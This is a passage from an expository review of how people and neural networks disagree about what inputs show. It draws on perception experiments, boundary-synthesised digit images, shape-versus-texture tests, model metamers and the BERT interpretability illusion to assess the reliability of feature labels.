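Wallisch found that people who believed the dress was in shadow were more likely to see white and gold. The share who saw those colors differed from that of other groups by up to about 20 percentage points in the first run and 40 in the second. This evidence is hard to interpret on its own, because somebody who sees a white dress might infer the shadow afterwards. Early risers, who have presumably spent more time in bluish daylight, also saw white and gold more often than people who stay up late. This comparison avoids the problem, since how a photograph looks to somebody does not determine when they get up. But bedtime is only a rough proxy for the light a person has been exposed to.

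Experiments that changed the picture provide better evidence. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues placed the dress in scenes with obvious lighting and showed them to 1,127 people. Most saw white and gold under bluish light and blue and black under yellowish light, whatever they had seen in the original. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, instead scrambled the photograph to remove some of the information about lighting. They tested 24 people from each camp, and the difference between the camps shrank. Assumed lighting therefore probably explains much of the disagreement, but nobody has fully explained why people assume different lighting.

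### Speech sounds

Language produces lasting differences between groups of people. Miyawaki and colleagues (1975), in *An effect of linguistic experience*, tested 21 Japanese and 39 American adults on 13 synthetic sounds that ran in small steps from "ra" to "la", two syllables that English distinguishes but Japanese does not. The steps changed the third formant, one of the frequency bands that the vocal tract amplifies. This formant helps English speakers tell *r* from *l*.

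The Americans perceived the series *categorically*. They could easily tell apart two sounds on either side of the boundary between *r* and *l*, but struggled with two sounds just as far apart on the same side. The Japanese listeners heard a gradual series with no boundary. The groups differed only when they heard the sounds as speech, which suggests that the difference came from experience with language and not from the ears. MacKain, Best and Strange (1981), in *Categorical perception of English /r/ and /l/ by Japanese bilinguals*, also found categorical perception in an American comparison group.

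The listeners had to tell sounds apart, so they differed in what they heard, not just in the words they chose. By analogy, an observer might look at a feature's top inputs and miss a distinction the feature depends on. That observer would confidently write a label that leaves out the distinction, and a colleague with the same background wouldn't catch the mistake.

### Everyday words

People also disagree about where everyday categories end. In 1973, the linguist William Labov studied how people named drinking and eating vessels of different heights and widths. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, report that the boundary between cups and bowls varied from person to person, and that people disagreed more about unusual vessels than typical ones. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) likewise found that people disagreed about whether borderline items belonged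 to other categories, and that they sometimes reversed their own earlier answers.

Marti and colleagues tried to count how many versions of a common concept people have. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one a target, either an animal such as a finch or an American politician such as Abraham Lincoln. Participants saw 36 pairs of other animals or politicians and chose which one in each pair was more similar to the target. A typical question was whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every question appeared twice.

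People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so most of their answers were not guesses. Marti and colleagues found that two different people agreed only 50 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent across concepts. Those figures are hard to take at face value, because when everybody chooses between two answers, the average agreement between pairs of people can hardly fall below 50 per cent, even if the group splits evenly. An average of 50 per cent would also require a nearly even split on almost every question, even one as easy as whether a finch is more like a robin or a whale.

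Marti and colleagues counted concepts without relying on that figure, by grouping people who gave similar patterns of answers. Their statistical method balances keeping the number of groups small against predicting the answers of the people in each, and it allows for the 12 per cent of answers that people changed. With samples of up to 100 people per concept, they found 5 to 13 groups for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians. Using a method that ecologists use to estimate unseen species, they estimated that the wider population has still more groups, and they conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

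This variation is between people, but the repeat questions were asked in the same session, so they can't show whether the differences last for months. Two people could identify every finch correctly and still disagree about whether a finch is more like an ostrich than a seal. Participants also overestimated how many others would agree with them. This may be the most useful result for labels, because a person who writes one may not realise that someone else would have described the same inputs differently.

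### Images from the boundaries of networks

Researchers have also used artificial networks to find images that people classify differently. A network that classifies handwritten digits gives each digit from 0 to 9 a probability. Its *decision boundary* between 3 and 7 is the set of images for which it gives those two digits equal probability. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), Wei, Zhang and colleagues suspected that people would disagree about images near such boundaries.

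They trained five classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and produced new images in two ways. *Uncertainty guidance* looks for an image that leaves one network undecided between two digits. *Controversial guidance* looks for an image that one network confidently classifies as a 3, say, while another confidently classifies it as a 7. The second method minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = H\bigl(p_1(y \mid x),\, q_1(y)\bigr) + H\bigl(p_2(y \mid x),\, q_2(y)\bigr)$$

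Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two networks give to each digit $y$ for image $x$, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the target probabilities. The cross-entropy $H$ falls as the networks' probabilities approach the targets. Uncertainty guidance uses only the first term, with a target of one half for each of two digits.

Minimising this quantity alone tends to produce images that people can't recognise. Wei and colleagues therefore combined it with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic image by removing a little noise at each step. After each step they also adjusted the image slightly to reduce $\mathcal{L}$:

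$$x_{t-1} = \text{denoise}(x_t) - \gamma\, \nabla_{x_t} \mathcal{L}$$

$\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. Images were then kept only if they met their targets. Under uncertainty guidance, both digits needed a probability above 0.4. Under controversial guidance, each network had to give its intended digit a probability above 0.9. Another network, trained on the judgements of 276 people, removed images that didn't look like digits at all.

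Next they asked 400 people to name the digit in 500 images each, with no time limit. They excluded 154 people who gave the right answer on fewer than 70 per cent of the check images. According to the main text, that left 246 people and 116,715 answers for 19,943 images, or about six answers per image. The appendix gives the number of answers as 123,000.

The researchers measured disagreement with *entropy*, which is zero when everybody gives the same answer and rises as answers spread more evenly over more digits. More than half of the images had an entropy clearly above zero. Many of the others had an entropy close to zero, so people largely agreed about them even though they were made to be ambiguous. Some pairs of digits divided people much more easily than others. More than 35 per cent of the images between 1 and 7 or between 4 and 9 produced the intended split, compared with fewer than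 3 per cent of those between 1 and 8.

The test for an intended split was not very strict. At least 80 per cent of answers had to go to the two target digits, and each digit had to receive at least 10 per cent. With six answers, one person choosing the second digit was enough to meet the 10 per cent minimum, and that person might have pressed the wrong key. For about 80 per cent of images, most answers went to one or both of the targets, but this figure includes images on which everyone chose the same target.

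Wei and colleagues first trained their networks further on everybody's answers, which improved predictions of people's choices on new boundary images by about 20 per cent. They then trained a separate copy on each person's own answers. This added about 5 per cent on average, and predictions improved for 241 of the 246 people. The gain was largest for the images that divided people most. Slips of the finger should be unpredictable, so the extra accuracy suggests that part of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people.

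A second experiment tested this more directly. Eighteen people came to the laboratory in groups of three, which made 18 pairs, and each person named 500 digits. Wei and colleagues fitted a model to each person and, for each pair, generated about 180 images that the two models classified differently, for example as a 3 by one and a 7 by the other. The share of images on which the pair split between the two intended digits was only about 3 percentage points higher than with the earlier images. But when the two people split, the share of splits in the direction the models predicted rose by about 12 percentage points, which random errors alone would not explain.

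The original networks predicted human disagreement much less well than the retrained ones. For one network, the rank correlation between its uncertainty about an image and people's disagreement was 0.08 before training on human answers and 0.74 afterwards. The choice of images may partly explain the low starting figure, since controversial guidance produces images about which a network is confident whether or not people agree. Even so, the researchers could find ambiguous images near a network's boundary but could not use the boundary to predict well which of them would divide people most. Wei and colleagues repeated the procedure with natural images from nine ImageNet classes and again found that models fitted to individuals predicted their answers better.

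Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, applied uncertainty guidance to facial expressions. They generated faces between pairs of six emotions, such as anger and fear, and showed each face for a fifth of a second. After they excluded inattentive participants, 66 of 100 people remained, with 22,450 answers to 1,678 images, or about 13 per image. Disagreement was more common than with digits, and most images had an entropy between 0.5 and 2. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from the network's boundary, because emotions are harder to name than digits, the faces appeared only briefly, and the experiment didn't compare them with ordinary photographs of faces.

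Training on everyone's answers helped here too, raising the correlation with human disagreement from 0.26 to 0.85 in one network. Fitting a model to each person added another 1 to 3.5 per cent to its accuracy, depending on the network. These gains suggest that people differ from one another, but neither team measured how often the same person would answer differently when shown the same image again. It is therefore unknown how much of the disagreement comes from individuals being inconsistent.

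### Typical and borderline inputs

Most of these experiments used stimuli made or chosen for their ambiguity. People agree much more about typical examples, as Labov found with cups and McCloskey and Glucksberg with other categories. If a feature's top inputs are typical members of a familiar category, observers should usually agree about what each one shows.

None of these researchers studied lists of top inputs, so applying their results to labels requires an inference. That inference is most plausible for units in the last layer of an image classifier, where each unit stands for one class. The photographs that most strongly activate the "dog" unit probably show dogs that people would recognise at once, and a borderline animal would more likely appear further down the ranking.

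However, an image that strongly activates a network may not look typical to people. Under controversial guidance, Wei and colleagues kept only images that two networks classified as different digits, each with a probability above 0.9, yet some of these images divided human observers. They were not top inputs, since the researchers generated them for the purpose and a network may give other images a higher probability. But they show that people can find an image borderline even when a network classifies it confidently. This kind of mismatch is probably more likely for units in the middle of a network, which may not correspond to any familiar category. The spoon that activated Olah and colleagues' fur unit was a good example of what the unit responds to, even though it was a very poor example of fur.

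People could agree perfectly about what each input shows and still disagree about whether to label a feature "dogs" or "fur". Most of the experiments asked people to choose from fixed options, such as the digits 0 to 9, whereas a person who writes a label has to decide which shared property to mention. Annotators who read the sentences that most strongly activated features of BERT disagreed about what those sentences had in common.

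## Images that networks and people sort differently

Even if people agree that a feature's top images show cats, the network may have grouped the images by fur. Researchers have therefore made images that fit one grouping but not the other. They have also given people and a network the same sorting task and compared the results.

### Shape against texture

Many researchers used to think that convolutional networks recognise an object by combining edges into parts and parts into a whole shape. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using *cue-conflict images* that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin.

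The experiment started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, such as animal skin or a mass of bottles, in 16 categories. It used only pictures that four networks classified correctly, so that each object and texture was recognizable to the networks on its own. An algorithm called style transfer then blended textures into objects to make 1,280 images. The algorithm adjusts an image until a network's activations have the same layout as they do for the object picture, and the same channels respond together as for the texture picture, regardless of where in the image this happens.

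People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and picked one of the 16 categories. The researchers counted the answers that matched the shape, $N_s$, and those that matched the texture, $N_t$, ignored the rest, and calculated the share based on shape:

$$B = \frac{N_s}{N_s + N_t}$$

The share was 95.9 per cent for people. Among the four networks, all trained on ImageNet, it was 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 per cent for GoogLeNet (also known as Inception-V1), 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 per cent for VGG-16.

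Networks may prefer texture partly because they can classify most ImageNet photographs with little use of shape. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects, still had the right class among its first five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images gave shape-based answers 81 per cent of the time, so the preference for texture comes at least partly from the original training images, where texture and shape usually occur together.

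Later researchers doubted the size of the gap. The texture in a cue-conflict image usually fills the background as well as the object, so the image may contain more texture than shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background gradually changed from white to its original texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture raised the shape score of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did. Editing the test images can't change what a network has learned, so the score partly reflects the images rather than the network.

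*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that the ratio does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent right. The score also depends on which answers the network may give. When convolutional networks trained on ImageNet could choose any of its 1,000 classes, they recognised the shape in 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent. When they could choose only from the benchmark's own categories, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. Calculated from these averages, the shape share is about 16 per cent under the first rule and 40 per cent under the second. The networks lean towards texture either way, but the exact percentage is not very meaningful.

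The figure for people may also be too high. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in images from the benchmark and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. People had recognised nearly all the texture pictures before the blending, so blending probably made some textures hard to recognise. Someone who can't recognise the texture has to answer by shape or guess.

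More recent training methods reduce the preference for texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image models relied mainly on texture when tested on a new set of images whose shape and texture conflict, while models that also learned from language relied much more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar result for networks whose training imitated the development of human vision. We therefore cannot assume that every current network prefers texture. Whether a unit labelled "cat" needs the outline, the fur or both can depend on the network's training.

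### Model metamers

Somebody has to think of shape and texture before making a cue-conflict image. *Model metamers* can reveal a difference that nobody has thought of. In research on perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks by searching for an image $x$ that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image $x_0$:

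$$x^{*} = \arg\min_x \; d\bigl(h_k(x),\, h_k(x_0)\bigr)$$

Here $h_k(x)$ is the network's state at stage $k$, and $d$ is a normalised distance between two states. As in image synthesis, the search starts from noise and adjusts only the pixels. Each stage in these networks depends only on the stages before it, so two images that match at stage $k$ also match at every later stage, including the output. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of randomly paired natural images match each other, and the network put it in the same class as the original.

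If two images produce the same state at a layer, they activate every unit and every direction in that layer equally. So if a photograph of a dog is the top input for a feature in that layer, a good metamer of the photograph will activate the feature almost as strongly.

Metamers looked much like the originals at early stages, but many looked like noise at late stages. Twenty-two people sorted metamers from five image classifiers into 16 categories, and their accuracy fell from stage to stage until it was close to chance (about 6 per cent). Five networks trained on larger collections gave the same result with another 21 people. Two networks that recognise spoken words also gave the same result, and their late-stage metamers sounded like noise to people.

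Feather and colleagues also tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without category names by giving similar activations to different versions of the same image. People could not recognise these networks' late-stage metamers either, so training on category names doesn't explain the result. Training on the repainted ImageNet didn't help, so a preference for texture is not the main cause. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images altered to make it err, made late-stage metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than natural images.

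Other networks often failed on the same images as people. They mostly could not recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, and across 219 stages of many image networks, the metamers that people recognised best were also those that other networks recognised best. Much of the mismatch with people therefore seems to be specific to each network rather than common to all networks. People may have similar peculiarities, but nobody can make metamers for an individual person without detailed access to that person's brain. Feather and colleagues argue that networks can avoid such peculiarities, since some changes in training and design reduce them.

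These noise-like images do limited practical damage to labels, because no ordinary input pool contains them. The label "dog" could still predict a feature's activation on photographs very well, but it would be wrong as a claim about everything the feature responds to. A legible synthesised image might not reveal the error. Researchers often make synthesised images legible by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. When Feather and colleagues did this, people recognised the metamers more often, because the penalty made the images look more natural. It did not change the network.

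### Controversial stimuli

An unrecognisable metamer is evidence against one network as a model of human vision, but it doesn't show whether another network would do better. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) compared networks by making images that the networks classify differently and asking people to judge those images. The aim was to choose between networks, since no human answer can match two networks that detect different digits in the same image. Wei and colleagues later adapted the method to study disagreement between people.

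For networks $A$ and $B$ and two classes $y_a$ and $y_b$, the score that the search maximises is

$$c(x) = \min\bigl\{\, p_A(y_a \mid x),\; 1 - p_A(y_b \mid x),\; p_B(y_b \mid x),\; 1 - p_B(y_a \mid x) \,\bigr\}$$

Each $p$ is the probability a network assigns to a class being present in image $x$. If $A$ gives 0.9 to "7" and 0.05 to "3", while $B$ gives 0.8 to "3" and 0.1 to "7", the four terms are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, and the score is 0.8. Because the score is the minimum of the four terms, it is high only when both networks are confident. Golan and colleagues started from noise and accepted images with scores of at least 0.75.

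In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of nine networks, and in 100 ordinary images of handwritten digits. The researchers correlated each person's ratings with each network's probabilities. Because people differ, even a perfect model of the average person would not reach a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore also measured how well the average of the other participants' ratings predicted each person's ratings.

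When both networks were standard classifiers, people usually saw no digit in the images, so both networks differed from people. Even a classifier that had also trained on images without digits classified them as digits. The network that best predicted people's ratings learned a separate model of what each digit looks like, but standard classifiers predicted people better on the ordinary digits alone. A second experiment, with seven networks, small colour photographs and 60 people, had a similar outcome. A network trained both to classify images and to judge how plausible they are predicted people best overall, and a standard classifier predicted them best on the ordinary photographs. In both experiments, other people predicted a person's judgements better than any network did.

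A network can sort ordinary images the way people do while relying on something people never notice. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, which differ because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. They cite Ilyas and colleagues (2019) for the claim that networks may use predictive patterns that are invisible to people. If a unit responded to such a pattern, the images that activate it most might all show pets, and annotators could all agree that it detects pets and still be wrong.

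Golan, Siegelman and colleagues' *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements* applies the method to language. It uses pairs of sentences chosen so that one language model gives the first sentence a higher probability and another model gives the second a higher probability.

### Dimensions that seem to share a meaning

All of these images are artificial, so the results leave open whether, on ordinary photographs, a feature labelled "animal" represents much the same thing as a person's idea of an animal. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) tests this most directly.

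Mahner and colleagues used a task in which an observer looks at three objects and picks the odd one out. For people, they took 4.7 million existing judgements about photographs of 1,854 objects. For the network VGG-16, they simulated 20 million choices from the activations in its second-to-last layer, using 24,102 photographs of the same objects, 13 of each. They measured the similarity of two photographs by the dot product of their activations, found by multiplying each unit's two activations and adding up the results. The two most similar photographs formed a pair, and the third was the odd one out. For example, suppose a layer has two units, whose activations are (3, 1) for a dog, (2, 2) for a cat and (0, 3) for a car. The dot products are 8 for dog and cat, 6 for cat and car, and 3 for dog and car, so the car is the odd one out.

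They then fitted the same statistical model to both sets of choices. It gives every object $i$ a list of values $\mathbf{y}_i$, one for each dimension, none of them negative. The probability that $i$ and $j$ are the pair that belongs together, with $k$ as the odd one out, is

$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{y}_i \cdot \mathbf{y}_j}}{e^{\mathbf{y}_i \cdot \mathbf{y}_j} + e^{\mathbf{y}_i \cdot \mathbf{y}_k} + e^{\mathbf{y}_j \cdot \mathbf{y}_k}}$$

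With two dimensions, one for animals and one for roundness, a dog and a cat might both have the values (2, 0) and a ball (0, 2). The dot product is 4 for dog and cat and 0 for the other two pairs, so the model gives the ball about a 96 per cent chance of being the odd one out. The fitting procedure chooses values that predict the observed choices well and favours solutions in which most values are zero. It started with 150 dimensions and discarded those used for hardly any object. Mahner and colleagues repeated it 32 times from different starting points and kept the most reproducible solution, which had 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

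Twelve people then looked at a grid of 30 images for each of the network's dimensions and wrote up to five labels. The top row held the images with the highest values, and the four rows below it held progressively weaker ones, so the labellers saw more than the usual top ten. The human dimensions already had labels from an earlier study. Many of the labels were easy to understand, such as "food-related", "round" or "green".

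Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, also judged whether each one was visual, semantic (concerned with what an object is or what it is for) or a mixture. They agreed in 82 per cent of cases, and a third rater settled the rest. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while a much larger share of the network's were visual or mixed. In the preprint's supplement, Mahner and colleagues report the same pattern for four other networks, though the lean towards visual dimensions was weaker in CLIP, which learns to match images with text. Several of VGG-16's dimensions represented simple shapes such as boxes and tubes, so even a network that classifies images by texture can represent some shape.

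The usual checks, made on the network alone, seemed to confirm the labels. A weighted sum of the layer's activations accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in each of the network's dimensions, so each dimension was close to being a direction in the layer. Mahner and colleagues could therefore calculate its value for any new image. Heat maps of the parts of a photograph that mattered most to a dimension fitted its label, as did images synthesised to maximise the dimension. The results from edited photographs, such as one in which a white toilet was made black, largely fitted the labels too.

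Mahner and colleagues compared each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most across the objects. A few pairs reached a correlation of 0.80, and the rest declined gradually from there. Images with high values on both dimensions of a pair looked as the shared meaning would suggest, but images with a high value on one and a low value on the other did not.

| Dimension | High for people, low for the network | High for the network, low for people |
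|---|---|---|
| Animal-related | animals | natural objects, cages, mesh |
| String-related | string-like objects | objects that are not string-like, perhaps because they are thin and curvy |

"Animal" fairly describes the images at the top of both lists, but the network's dimension misses some animals and includes some cages. Cages and mesh often appear in photographs of animals, which may be why the dimension includes them, though Mahner and colleagues didn't test this. The problem was found by comparing the network directly with people, not by any of the checks on the network alone.

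They also measured which dimensions each choice depended on by removing one dimension at a time and recalculating the probabilities. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network picked the same odd one out but relied on quite different dimensions.

The animal and string examples are illustrations from highly correlated pairs, so they don't show what share of labels would fail in this way. Some disagreement was also certain, because at a correlation of 0.80 one dimension accounts for only 64 per cent of the variation in the other. People may use knowledge about objects when they have time to compare them, and rely more on appearance when they recognise something at a glance. Mahner and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that the network would still be a poor model of how people judge similarity. The instructions given to participants don't explain the disagreement. They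 originally told people to attend to the object, whereas the network processes the whole picture, but in a separate experiment with 622 participants, telling people to attend to the entire image made no detectable difference to their choices.

### Whether representations converge

Other evidence suggests that networks and people have much in common. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examines more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with varied designs and training tasks. Some dimensions recurred across the networks at every depth, and they included high-level semantic properties as well as simple image statistics. If unrelated networks learn the same dimensions, these may reflect something about natural images rather than accidents of one training run. That would strengthen the case, drawn from Quine, for expecting networks and people to group images alike.

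The finding is compatible with the unrecognisable metamers, because a network can have some dimensions that most networks share and others that are its own, and a metamer has to match the original on all of them. Feather and colleagues conclude that networks have both properties that the task requires and peculiarities of their own. A label is therefore safer for a dimension that recurs across many networks than for one found in a single network.

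Much of the case for convergence rests on numerical measures of similarity, which are less informative about individual features than they may appear. A common one, *representational similarity analysis*, measures how similar every pair of objects is in each system, then correlates the two sets of similarities. Mahner and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.55 between people and VGG-16. This is good evidence that the two systems organise the objects in partly similar ways. The similarity wasn't due to one or two dimensions, since it took 40 of the network's dimensions to capture 95 per cent of it. But the correlation alone doesn't show that the network groups cages with animals.

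Even a perfect score would not mean that individual units match. Suppose one network has a unit for fur and a unit for grass, and a second network has a unit for their sum and a unit for their difference, each divided by the square root of 2:

| Image | First network (fur, grass) | Second network (sum, difference) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on snow | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Empty lawn | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
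| Dog on a lawn | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

In both networks, the dot product is 0 for the first two images and 1 for every other pair. Because these similarities match, the analysis treats the networks as the same. But "fur" is a correct label for a unit only in the first network. In the second, fur is a direction that combines both units.

Similarity measures also cover only the stimuli that were tested. Feather and colleagues tested networks that ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, and people couldn't recognise metamers generated from the networks' late layers. Networks that matched the brain better did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports the same problem with models of hearing. Networks with and without adversarial training made almost identical predictions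 of brain responses to natural sounds, so the researchers synthesised sounds on which the predictions differed.

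## Looking at other inputs: new collections, weaker responses and random directions

A label, like a similarity score, depends on the inputs used to produce it, so one way to test a label is to look at other inputs. A researcher can rank a different collection by how strongly each input activates the feature, or read the inputs that activate it only weakly. A researcher can also rank the original collection along random directions and check whether those lists look any less meaningful than the feature's.

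### One unit, several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for units with clear meanings in BERT, a language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. They found consistent meanings for many units using one collection of text, but could not confirm many of those meanings using another.

Their full experiment used 624,712 sentences from four collections: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering collection, 203,736 other samples of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. BERT puts a marker at the start of every input, and the researchers used the final layer's output at that marker as a summary of the sentence. This output has 768 numbers, one per unit, so each unit has one activation per sentence.

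The sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 in any one collection would have supported a confident label, but the pattern differed between collections. On Quora, the sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering collection, they described historical events and began with a date, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

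To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed three kinds of ten-sentence sets: the top inputs of randomly chosen units, the top inputs of random directions, and random sentences. Two annotators judged whether at least three sentences in each set shared a pattern, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew which collection a set came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

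| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit's top inputs | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| A random direction's top inputs | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Chance alone would rarely produce the patterns in the top inputs. These patterns covered about seven of the ten sentences on average, compared with five when annotators found a pattern in random sentences. But the patterns differed between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four collections, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. That average may come from only a few units, since the counts for the four collections add up to only 25 sets.

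A label such as "songs" therefore correctly describes unit 221's top inputs from Quora but does not predict its top inputs from Wikipedia. The experiment can't rule out that the unit responds to a single property shared by questions about songs, dated events and emptied pockets. It does show that reading any one of the lists would not have revealed such a property.

### Where the patterns come from

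Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the problem to three sources: the collections, the way BERT arranges sentences, and the annotators.

Each collection contains a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy, using BERT's summary of the sentence, so the four collections mostly occupy different regions of the space of possible states. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each collection.

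This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. BERT places similar sentences close together, so if one sentence about songs is far along a direction, its neighbours probably are too. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A *global* concept has a direction along which sentences about mathematics become more common, whatever the starting point.
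- A *dataset-level* concept has such a direction only within the region that one collection occupies.
- A *local* concept is a cluster of sentences about mathematics, with no direction along which they become steadily more common.

A made-up layer with two units shows how local concepts can produce convincing lists of sentences. Suppose the sentences on each topic form a tight cluster, and a researcher ranks all the sentences along the direction (0.8, 0.6).

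| Topic | Collection | State | Activation along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | A | (5, 0) | 4.0 |
| Football | A | (0, 5) | 3.0 |
| Weather | A | (−4, −4) | −5.6 |
| History | B | (4, 2) | 4.4 |
| Geography | B | (−3, 1) | −1.8 |

The direction's top inputs are all about songs in collection A and all about history in collection B. If the researcher turns the direction to (0.6, 0.8), the top inputs in collection A are about football instead. The layer has no special direction for songs. Nearly every direction gives a coherent list because some cluster usually lies further along it than the others.

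Merging the two collections would hide the songs, because the ten strongest sentences would all be about history. Something similar could happen in BERT. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each unit's top ten activations in pairs of collections, the two ranges overlapped only 38 per cent of the time. In the other cases, a merged list of ten would come entirely from one collection. Ranking each collection separately keeps the strongest sentences from both.

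To test whether annotators were seeing local clusters, the researchers compared two sets of similarities: those between a top sentence and its nearest neighbours in the full space, and those between the top sentences themselves. If the top sentences all come from one cluster, the two sets should overlap. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.026 for directions that annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Both values are very low, so the result is better evidence that local clusters contribute to the patterns than that they explain most of them.

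BERT does seem to have some global directions. For 915 tokens that were common in all four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Five groups can be ranked by frequency in 120 ways, two of which are steady, so a steady trend would occur by chance 1.7 per cent of the time. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of unit and token had a steady trend. In all four collections, 1.9 per cent did, which would happen by chance for about one pair in 13 million if the collections were independent. Many of the tokens with the most trends were words such as "can", "is" and "are", so some of these directions may reflect kinds of sentences rather than topics.

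A unit can also have a global meaning that is not apparent from its top inputs. Most sentences involve several concepts, so ten sentences that activate a unit through one concept may happen to share another. A direction may also combine several global concepts. If it combines ten, its top ten sentences could include one example of each, and an observer would see no pattern.

Unusual sentences explain only part of the result. The 1 per cent of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of the places in the units' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top input for 56 units, so someone reading the lists one by one might conclude that many units detect rap lyrics. But the changing patterns persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1 or 10 per cent of questions.

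The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 in 25 sets, sometimes seeing more than one in the same ten sentences. The two also disagreed about 38 per cent of the random sets. An annotator's habits can therefore affect whether they write a label at all, as well as which pattern it describes.

### Random directions

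The BERT experiment used random directions as a control to test whether units are special. If a unit's top inputs share a property because the unit is dedicated to that property, the top inputs for random directions should be less coherent. They were about as coherent as those for units.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported the same thing for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They ranked handwritten digits by the activations of single units and then along random directions. The top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Both kinds of list also seemed meaningful when they repeated the comparison with AlexNet and ImageNet photographs. They concluded that a layer's information lies in the whole activation space rather than in its individual units.

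The evidence in that paper consists of rows of pictures that the researchers judged by eye. They did not hide which rows came from units, and they had no rows of random pictures for comparison. The BERT experiment had both safeguards but only 25 and 33 sets, so its results are compatible with a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reaches the opposite conclusion about AlexNet using a stricter measure. The measure compares the region of an image where a unit is active with the region that shows a known concept, and scores the match by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. The researchers then rotated the layer's axes at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of units. The scores fell significantly in both networks tested. If interpretability belonged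 to the space as a whole, they should have stayed about the same, because the rotation preserves all the information in the layer. For most concepts, the best single unit also matched better than the best rotated direction.

Both results can be true. An observer who is free to name any shared property will find one in most lists of top inputs, but a rotated direction may still fail to match any particular concept closely. A random-direction control is therefore good evidence against inferring that a unit is dedicated to a property because its top inputs share it. If the top inputs for random directions share a property just as often, finding one doesn't distinguish the unit from those directions.

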